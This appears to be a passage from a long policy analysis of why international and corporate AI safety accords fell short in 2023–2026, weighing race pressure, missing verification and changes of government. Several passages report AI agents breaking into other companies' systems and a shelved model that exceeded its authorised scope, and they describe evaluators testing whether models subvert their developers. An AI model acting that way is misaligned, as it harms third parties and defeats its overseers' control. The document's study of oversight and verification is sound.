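Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this lets others see what the company does but doesn't slow it down. Both steps that would slow development need other developers or governments to act. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed with Amodei, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

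Antitrust law is one obstacle to a contract between the two companies, even if their leaders agree. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and American courts condemn some agreements between competitors without considering their justification. Lawfare warned that courts might treat a pause this way, because it could look like a detailed deal between competitors about when to bring products to market. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may also deter milder cooperation, such as joint safety testing. So companies may be unable to reach the outcome worth 3 to each, even if they all want it.

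These requests can also be read more cynically. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that slows everyone would help the leading company keep its lead. This makes Amodei's word weaker evidence of race pressure, though he may still be right about it.

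In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi suggests a good way to find out how much this rivalry matters to Amodei, which is to ask whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would still refuse, rivalry can't be his only reason. thezvi suspects he would refuse, since Amodei also cites the benefits of AI and believes it can be built safely.

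### Washington and Beijing

Competition between companies and competition between countries need different solutions. Congress could largely solve the problem between OpenAI and Anthropic by requiring every American developer to take the same precautions, but no authority can impose the same requirement on both the United States and China.

American officials have mostly argued against constraints by citing competition with China. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned other governments against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. In August 2026, David Sacks, an investor Trump had chosen as his AI adviser after the 2024 election, argued that mandatory testing would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints", as quoted by Fortune (2026). Sacks's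 claim is at least too simple, because China already has its own security assessments for public-facing generative AI.

Amodei's September essay did not change the administration's mind. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a commentary in The New Indian Express, quotes both men and compares their statements with a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In that model, an agreement is rational in fewer situations as the winner's advantage grows. If officials believe that winning is worth almost everything, they will see almost any limit on American developers as too great a disadvantage.

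The model has four possible outcomes: both players pause, both race, both prefer a pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the one behind sprints to catch up. The commentary argues that Amodei has the last case in mind, and that his plan relies too much on restricting China's chips. In the model, the country behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, and cutting off its chips doesn't change how it sees a catastrophe.

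Chinese reactions to the essay were hostile too. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that the state-run Global Times called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto also says Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", though that phrase may have come from state media.

These comments are objections to American control over the terms, and they don't show whether China would race if the United States slowed down. Amodei had given some grounds for the objections. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so under his plan both countries would be careful but China would be kept behind. Trump and Xi still agreed later that month to hold a regular dialogue on AI, but a dialogue doesn't require either country to give up anything in the race.

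Fear of China hasn't stopped Washington from slowing American companies. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, Fortune reported. Export controls are partly meant to keep technology from rivals, so officials could have seen these delays as part of the competition. But they are unlikely to have thought every week was vital.

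It is also uncertain how close the race between the countries is. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thezvi thinks the lead is larger still. If they are right, competition with China is a poor reason to refuse a delay of a few weeks, though it might justify refusing one of several years.

### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence against this explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic both held back in 2026, although no accord required it and their rivals had not agreed to do the same.

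Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. It paused training again in September after further incidents with its agents. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

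Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. Its CEO, Amodei, later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. In November, he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining (the first large stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

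Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses quite well. After its agents had broken into other companies' systems, OpenAI had to weigh the loss from a short delay against the chance that the agents would do it again. In the payoff table, the expected payoff from racing had probably fallen by more than one point. Liability would have lowered it too, since the victims of a second attack could argue that OpenAI had known about the danger. The shelved model is also weak evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice, because few businesses want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions.

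Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to explain this way. Amodei said the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", and that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Hugging Face breach may still have influenced him, since in September he had given it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

Reputation may be a bigger part of the answer for Anthropic. The company went public eleven days before Amodei announced the delay, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had little to do with his essay, because an index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy shares. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, where it warned investors that safety measures "could slow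 our capability gains relative to competitors".

Amodei has argued for years that a good reputation on safety helps a company compete. He says many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he claims, those companies become more interested in the practice. If this works as well as he says, a developer that holds back gets better staff and perhaps more customers. If the benefit were large enough, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that races. Amodei admits that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

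The length of a pause matters mainly relative to the company's lead. A company four months ahead loses about a third of its lead in a six-week pause, but only about a ninth in a two-week pause. The Mythos delay was probably the most expensive, because it lasted four months and Anthropic already had the model. The later pretraining delay did not interrupt current sales. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, and any revenue lost to the delay will come later.

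OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at around the same time, so each lost less to the other than it would have by pausing alone. Alberto thinks the remaining developers will struggle to catch up with them. If so, both companies could wait with little risk to their lead, which fits the model in which a leader with a large lead takes more care. It fits less well with the claim by the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported by Semafor in early 2026, that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

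Perhaps the best measure of race pressure is the gap between Anthropic's own policy and what Amodei recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, while he recommends 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. Competition is the obvious reason for the difference, but the gap may overstate its effect, because Anthropic says it may lengthen its wait and Amodei risks little by recommending a long one that Congress may never require.

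### Promises that failed without a race

Signatories fell short on several promises even though keeping them would have given rivals little advantage. IBM and Samsung would hardly have lost customers by publishing a few pages on severe risks. The organisations missing from the OECD's second round would mostly have had to describe their existing practices, which doesn't delay a product. The White House signatories without a public bug bounty would probably have improved their products by setting one up.

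The explanation can be stretched to cover some of these cases. A company in a hurry may move its safety writers to more urgent work, which could be why Google published its full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro a month after the public got the model. But this can't explain why a company that no longer builds frontier models has no framework. A company could also be busy enough to miss a deadline even if it had no rivals.

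It is harder to judge whether rivalry stopped the Seoul plan for shared risk thresholds. A draft proposal would not have helped any foreign company, but an agreed threshold might have limited companies in the signatory countries and not those in China, which hadn't signed. That would have given officials another reason not to draft one. However, at the same summit the companies themselves had promised to set thresholds, and three Chinese developers eventually signed that promise. Without evidence that any government blocked the work because of China, neglect is at least as likely an explanation as rivalry.

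Race pressure therefore can't explain the accords' whole record. It applies best to promises that could delay a valuable product. Among the pledges graded so far, that mainly means the companies' promise not to develop or deploy dangerous models. Race pressure may also affect evaluators' access. thezvi says that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property, which they would worry about much less without competitors.

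The US–Chinese statement on nuclear weapons also fits the explanation. The two countries' rivalry is more intense than any between companies, but as far as anyone knows both have kept the promise. Neither would gain much by letting an AI system decide on a launch, and both would be in greater danger if it made a mistake, so each has good reason to keep the promise whatever the other does.

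## The third explanation: nobody could check

A developer that limits its own behavior because it expects its rivals to do the same needs a way to check whether they do. The AI accords mostly provided none. According to this explanation, signatories relaxed their restraints because nobody would notice and because they had little reason to believe that others were maintaining theirs.

Under this explanation, the lack of checks changed what signatories did. Observation bias is a different problem, in which signatories keep a promise but outsiders fail to see it.

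### What a check needs

A speed limit comes with a number on a sign, a police officer who may measure how fast you drive, and a fine. A promise about AI needs the same three things before others can hold a signatory to it:

- an observable standard, clear enough that two honest observers would usually agree on whether the signatory had met it
- someone entitled to look
- a consequence for a signatory that breaks the promise

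A published report meets the first two on its own, because anyone can see whether it exists and read it without permission. A mild consequence takes little effort to impose, since any journalist can list the companies that published nothing. But publication doesn't show that a report is accurate, and the company reports on the OECD's website are unverified.

A promise to secure model weights comes with no such proof. The security details have to stay secret, and a year with no known theft is weak evidence because a skilled thief may leave no trace. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has stopped a training run, because a data center training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The public learned about OpenAI's 2026 training pauses from OpenAI and had no good way to confirm how long they lasted.

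### What the accords contained

None of the main accords has all three elements.

| Accord | Observable standard | Someone entitled to look | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | For some promises, such as bug bounties | Nobody | None |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | A common questionnaire, added in 2025 | Anyone can read the answers, but nobody verifies them | None |
| Bletchley testing document, 2023 | No | Government testers, if the company agrees | None |
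| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | For the two promises with dates | Anyone | None |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | For publishing a framework; each company sets its own thresholds | Anyone for the framework; for the rest, whoever the company lets in | None |
| US–Chinese nuclear statement, 2024 | Fairly clear | Nobody | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | Nobody | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | Whether a company's own controls work as intended | An outside auditor or evaluator | No penalty, but a board committee hears about problems |
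| Paris Call, 2026 | Mostly still to be written | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | None |

Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments of 2023 and criticised the government for creating no way to monitor them. They suggested that companies publish a report six months after signing, listing what they had done on each promise. This would cost little and would add a deliverable pledge to every constraint pledge, but readers would still have to trust the company's account.

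Three years later, the texts included more provisions on who may check compliance, but hardly more on the consequences of violations. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found neither accountability mechanisms nor means of enforcement in the New Delhi declaration. The White House accord provides for outside auditors but names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The Élysée announced no system of sanctions for the Paris Call, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

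Through national law, a government with strict standards and a capable regulator could still supply the standard, the inspector and the fine for the Paris Call. In the text that the Dutch government published, signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and the American government did not sign.

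Companies can also face consequences unrelated to an accord. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### How likely detection has to be

A signatory that cares only about gains and losses will keep a promise if

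chance of detection × loss if detected ≥ gain from the breach

Suppose a signatory would gain 10 by breaking its promise and lose 40 if caught. The chance of detection then has to be at least 25% to deter it, because 0.25 × 40 = 10. If the loss were 200, a 5% chance would be enough. If the loss were 10, detection would have to be certain, and with a smaller loss no amount of checking would work.

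So better inspection may achieve little if developers lose little by being caught, as under accords with no penalties. In the earlier illustration, a four-week delay costs a developer $150 million. If exposure would cost it $600 million in lawsuits and lost customers, a 25% chance of detection is enough to make it wait. If exposure would bring only a week of bad press, costing perhaps $50 million, the developer would release the model even if detection were certain.

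Inspections don't have to be very good if they are frequent. If each inspection has a 10% chance of finding a breach, three independent inspections have about a 27% chance of finding it. Repeating inspections doesn't improve the odds if they all look in the same wrong place.

False alarms make the condition harder to meet, because a signatory that keeps its promise may be blamed anyway. If that happens 10% of the time in the first example, a signatory that keeps its promise can expect to lose 4, so the chance of catching a real breach has to rise from 25% to 35%. This matters for AI because the tests are unreliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to make sure that we can learn much from test results beyond the settings of the test.

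### When checking alone is enough

In the original race table, each developer did best by racing, no matter what the other did. Suppose instead that both now worry more about a disaster, so each does best if both hold back. These payoffs are also made up.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back too and only 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A wants to do whatever B does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody wanders off after a hare.

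A has to guess what B will do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to hold back too. If A thinks the chance is only 40%, it will race, and B may reason the same way. Both can then end up racing and getting 2 each, although both wanted the outcome worth 4. A reliable check solves this without any penalty, because neither has a reason to race once it can see that the other is holding back.

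In the original table, A would race even if it could see B holding back, because racing was always worth one point more. Checking would help only if a detected breach led to a penalty. That penalty would have to be at least one point if detection were certain, and at least four if the chance of detection were 25%. If the two companies face the same choice with every new model, B can impose the penalty itself by racing from then on, and A would lose a point each time. But B can do this only if it finds out about the breach, so this penalty also depends on checking.

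In both cases the check also has to come in time. If A learns in December that B has been training a more powerful model since June, A has already lost six months.

Nobody knows which table is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between companies. Anthropic's conditional promise to match its competitors' precautions looks more like the stag hunt. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them are careful. Without a way to check, it may never get that evidence and so may never have to act. For a company with stag-hunt preferences, the lack of verification can explain much of what looks like race pressure.

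### What outsiders could check

Verification methods range from reading a company's own reports to monitoring its chips, and the ones that would reveal the most are generally the least developed.

Companies already report on themselves, as in the OECD's system, but outside audits are newer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. An auditor who can read internal records and question staff has a fair chance of finding out whether a company followed its own procedures. Finding out whether its models are safe is much harder. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that the situation is "a mess" and that evaluations become less accurate as they cover more complex systems, such as groups of agents.

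Checks between countries are harder still, since the inspectors may be from a rival state. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets out ten methods, with precedents from nuclear, biological and other arms control, and groups them partly by whether the suspected country has to cooperate. Some methods need no permission. For example, a large data center uses a lot of electricity and is difficult to hide from satellites, although satellite images don't show what the chips inside are computing.

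*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centers, could often substitute for them. That makes the problem more political than technical. Inspectors have visited nuclear plants for decades, but no AI accord gives anyone the right to enter a data center.

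*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a framework with several layers of verification: mechanisms on AI chips, mechanisms outside the chips, and information from people, such as whistleblowers. A country that defeats one layer would still have to get past the rest. The framework is based on the one the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. When the agency gets an ambiguous result, it may have to recount everything in a facility, which is slow and expensive. AI inspectors would probably get ambiguous results often, because chips break, move and sit idle for innocent reasons.

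These methods suit a different kind of promise from the ones in the accords. Chip monitoring could help enforce a limit on the computing power a developer uses for training, because computing power can be measured. But the Seoul companies promised to keep risks below thresholds that they chose and worded themselves. A device on a chip cannot measure whether a safeguard is adequate, so somebody has to go inside the company and judge it.

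### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. By late November, Anthropic had done most of this for one group of evaluators, while OpenAI had signed contracts for a narrower arrangement.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive access to its internal systems. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may publicly dispute these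 without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies also run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't seem to meet that condition.

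OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through the terms:

- Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months.
- METR will first look for bad behavior in a single training run, OpenAI's largest to date that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward).
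- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's own tests, and can't tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

thezvi welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That last gap matters most for the accords. An evaluator could find that a model behaves well and still have no idea whether OpenAI kept its Seoul promise. It is also unclear how much of the work has begun. In mid-November, the start date of Apollo's project was still unknown, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит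 независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

The Apollo project does have an unusually clear standard. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Each claim could turn out to be false, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

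Employees may also be less willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three of them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, researchers who saw this will probably hesitate to volunteer concerns.

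Even good evaluators can do little more than publish their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. In the condition above, evaluators raise the chance of detection, but someone else still has to impose most of the loss.

### Public promises that still failed

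This explanation does not fit the failure of the Seoul threshold plan well. A threshold proposal would have been as visible as the scientific report, so anyone could see, without inspectors, that none had appeared.

Officials may have held back from writing thresholds partly because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But inspectors need a standard before they can inspect anything, and a first draft could have shown which thresholds were possible to check.

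The lack of verification can't explain the missing safety frameworks and bug bounties. In each case the standard was fairly clear and anyone could see whether a company had met it, but companies faced no consequences for failing.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

States have also signed serious arms agreements without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. More than 180 states have joined, although it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

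The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax from a military site killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. This is a clear example of a state breaking a promise because nobody had the right to inspect its facilities.

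But most members seem to have kept the same promise, although nobody can be certain, probably because they had little to gain from breaking it. Germs are unreliable weapons that can infect the attacker's own population, and the United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969. When a breach would gain a country almost nothing, even a tiny chance of detection is enough to deter it, but the Soviet leadership evidently thought the gain was large.

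A company with a finished frontier model also gains a lot by releasing it, so the Soviet case is probably the better guide to the Seoul promise of restraint. Neither the US nor China has much reason to cheat on their statement on nuclear weapons, so the other members are a better guide to that agreement.

### Signatories that may not want checks

Weak verification and broken promises could also have the same cause, since parties that don't want a promise to bind them have every reason to leave out inspections. Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose government and company secrets. The objection may have been sincere, a convenient way to avoid being inspected, or both.

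The embedded evaluators give this view some support. Giving six people laptops and desks required no new technology. Anthropic and OpenAI could have invited them in 2024, and the governments at Seoul could have asked for it. When the companies agreed to evaluators, both first sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, according to Reuters. They were worried about trade secrets, a real concern because the details that help an evaluator judge a model's risks can also help a competitor copy it.

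But Anthropic later accepted much less control, which is hard to reconcile with a simple wish to avoid scrutiny. Around the Paris summit of February 2025, it had also said that governments needed to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans. A company that already publishes a lot may expect such a rule to burden its rivals more, but by asking for the rule it would still be inviting someone to check.

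Refusals to sign are hard to interpret for the same reason. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, but six weeks earlier they had signed the White House accord, which commits them to outside assessment with fewer qualifications than the Paris Call does. They are therefore unlikely to have refused mainly to avoid being checked.

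## Changes of government, and the case that institutions come first

On 22 May 2024, ministers signed the Seoul statement with its plan for shared risk thresholds, and the same day Rishi Sunak called a British general election, which he lost six weeks later. Michelle Donelan, the minister who had announced the threshold plan, lost her seat. In December, South Korea's National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had chaired the leaders' session with Sunak, and Joe Biden left office in January 2025. When the threshold proposals were due in Paris that February, both hosts of the Seoul summit and the American president whose government had signed the statement were out of power.

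Another possible explanation is that the leaders who made the promises left office. A new leader gets little credit for keeping a predecessor's promise but has to accept its drawbacks, and may have won office by attacking that promise. A rival view is that there is little failure to explain, because governments need shared evidence and working institutions before they can agree on limits, and they are still building both.

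### Washington, London and the Paris statement

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order had required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. It was the closest the United States had come to making the companies' promises of openness compulsory. But Congress had never voted on it, so Trump could cancel it on his own.

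The Paris summit opened three weeks later. According to RUSI's commentary, American officials had reportedly insisted that its statement leave out existential risk, AI's effects on the environment and the United Nations. They evidently didn't get everything they wanted, since the final text had "sustainable" in its title. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he was not there to talk about AI safety, and the United States refused to sign. Many observers attributed the refusal to the statement's wording on diversity and inclusion.

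The British refusal fits this explanation less well. The government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security, which is a complaint that the text was too weak. It may also have wanted to stay close to Washington. But the new Labour government had come to office promising binding rules for the most powerful models, a stricter stated position than Sunak's. Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that it had yet to deliver them, and Britain still has no such law, even though the party that made the promise has stayed in power.

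### New names for the institutes

Three days after the summit closed, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security, no longer on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. That December the international network of institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

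The word "safety" disappeared from all three names within a year, but the two institutes kept testing models, and the American one signed agreements with more developers than it had under Biden. A minister who dislikes an inherited body can rename it, change its emphasis, and then present its results as his own.

### From safety to action to impact

The summits changed more than the institutes did. Their name went from AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to AI Action Summit in Paris and AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. At Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and a speaker at the opening dismissed existential risk as science fiction, according to RUSI. Safety was less central there than GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* had suggested shortly before the summit, when it described safety as still a core component,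 within one track called "Trust".

The French change came from a change of host, not an election, because each host sets its own agenda. Macron was president during the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, and his government had chosen the new name before Americans voted in November 2024.

Velasco and colleagues saw advantages in this arrangement in their 2025 briefing. A head of government who can shape a summit around national interests will put more effort into it, and other leaders are then more likely to come and sign something. The drawback is that the next host may care about something else. Velasco and colleagues also warned that later hosts might lack the first hosts' extensive knowledge of advanced AI safety.

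To keep some continuity, Velasco and colleagues proposed a small permanent team that would serve several hosts in a row, joint planning by the previous, current and next hosts, and extra meetings between summits to check progress on earlier promises. In their July 2026 update, they argued that the lack of such a structure was still limiting the summits' long-term effect on policy. They had also wanted hosts chosen two years ahead, which has more or less happened. The United Arab Emirates learned in February 2026 that it would host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

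In New Delhi, 89 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, far more than signed at Bletchley. DFRLab noted that the text mentions neither the new UN scientific panel on AI nor the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to open in Geneva five months later. Digital Watch said that new charters and coalitions kept appearing while promises from earlier summits got little follow-through. GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* had warned that when topics multiply, declarations accumulate and it gets harder to track what anyone agreed to.

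The threshold plan shows why a secretariat can matter. Somebody had to write to the 28 signatories in the autumn of 2024 and ask for a draft, but South Korea had finished hosting, France was planning a different kind of summit, and no one else was responsible for doing it.

### Why an office outlasts a negotiation

An institute has staff, a lease and a budget, so it carries on if a new government does nothing. An unfinished negotiation stops, because somebody has to keep sending drafts and persuading ministers to read them.

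A new government that ignores the projects it inherits will leave the institute running but let the negotiation lapse, because the institute ends only if somebody decides to close it, while the negotiation continues only if somebody decides to revive it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new government has a one-in-five chance of caring enough about any inherited project to act on it. The institute then has at least an 80% chance of surviving each change of government, and the negotiation has at most a 20% chance. After three changes, the institute's chance is still at least about 51%, while the negotiation's is under 1%.

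This also explains why the US–Chinese statement on nuclear weapons could survive Biden's departure. Once he and Xi Jinping had announced it, neither side had to do any more work. Constraints may differ from deliverables partly because they still need work after they are announced.

A budget line is only moderate protection, though. The American institute has never had a firm basis in law. In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, proposed to give it one, along with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That averages $100 million a year, about three and a half times the $28 million that NIST requested for 2027.

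### Pledges that weakened under their first owners

If lost owners were the main problem, constraint pledges should have done well until the owners left. Mostly they did not.

The White House commitments are the clearest test. The shortfalls that Wang and colleagues found all date from before the end of 2024, when Biden, who had collected the promises, was still president. The British institute's early trouble getting access to models likewise came while Sunak was prime minister, and access improved under Keir Starmer and Trump.

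The threshold plan also had some time before the governments behind it changed. Biden's administration had eight months left after Seoul, and the network of institutes met in that time without proposing a limit. The British election may well have hurt the plan, but there is no sign of a draft that a new minister discarded.

Sam Altman ran OpenAI and Dario Amodei ran Anthropic both when the companies signed at Seoul and when they loosened their frameworks, so a change of leadership doesn't explain the loosening. Politics still mattered indirectly, since Anthropic cited the anti-regulation climate as one of its reasons for the change. A company that made a pledge to please one administration has less reason to keep it once the next administration regards such pledges as a nuisance.

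The change of government best explains the American government's own conduct. It accounts for the revoked order, the refusal at Paris and the reversal on the military declarations, which the United States endorsed twice under Biden and declined to endorse under Trump. It can't explain most of what companies did, or the shortfalls before January 2025.

### Evidence first, limits later

Supporters of the institutions-first view would say the comparison is premature, because governments can't agree on what level of capability is dangerous until they can measure it, and can't enforce a limit without trained testers. DFRLab makes a similar point about the summits, which in its view were never structured to produce binding standards but did secure practical things such as the British institute. It wants the next stage to turn principles into durable processes through the UN dialogue, which Brookings'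 *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) dates to 6 July 2026.

On this view, documents and meetings also change the people who might later accept a limit. Velasco and colleagues say that the early summits strengthened the position of safety teams inside AI companies. An employee who wants a slower release may have a better chance of getting one if the chief executive has just signed a promise in front of a dozen heads of government.

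The ozone treaties are the best precedent for institutions coming first. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research, monitoring and exchanging information. It did not restrict any chemical, so anyone assessing it that summer would have found no constraints on behavior. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, the parties agreed to phase out these CFCs altogether and set up a fund to help poorer countries do the same.

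Climate is the worst precedent for the case that institutions come first. Governments founded a scientific panel in 1988 and signed a framework convention in 1992, with annual conferences and a secretariat, so they had better institutions than the AI summits have. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the first binding limits, but only for developed countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, much as each company at Seoul chose its own thresholds. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about 60% higher than in 1990.

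Since both efforts began with a convention and shared science, the order of events can't explain why one worked. Other differences probably do.

| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to change | A small number of chemical makers and their customers | Almost every industry and household | Perhaps a dozen developers, mostly in the US and China |
| Substitute | Within reach by the late 1980s | Expensive for decades | None; caution mostly means delay |
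| What inspectors could count | Tonnes of each chemical | Tonnes of each gas | Computing power, but not risk |
| Penalty for staying out | Members restricted trade with non-members | Almost none | None under the accords |
| Time from the first broad text to the first binding limits | Two and a half years | Five and a half years | No shared limits after three years |

AI resembles ozone in the first row of the table and is more like climate in the rest. By 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had come to support international limits and expected to sell the replacements. No AI developer has a safer product that customers would buy in place of a frontier model. Velasco and colleagues credit part of the Montreal Protocol's success to its clearly defined scope, but the AI summits have been moving away from a clearly defined scope. Scientific agreement may also be harder to reach on AI. IAPS's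 *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* argues that AI's effects are more difficult to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in national rivalry.

The ozone case also fits the institutions-first view imperfectly. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the year before firm evidence came out that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica. Negotiators set a provisional limit and tightened it as they learned more. The Seoul ministers could have done the same. Downs and colleagues also pointed out that most of the early cuts came before countries had ratified the protocol, so the case may mainly show that countries quickly adopt limits that cost them little.

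### The European Union's AI Act

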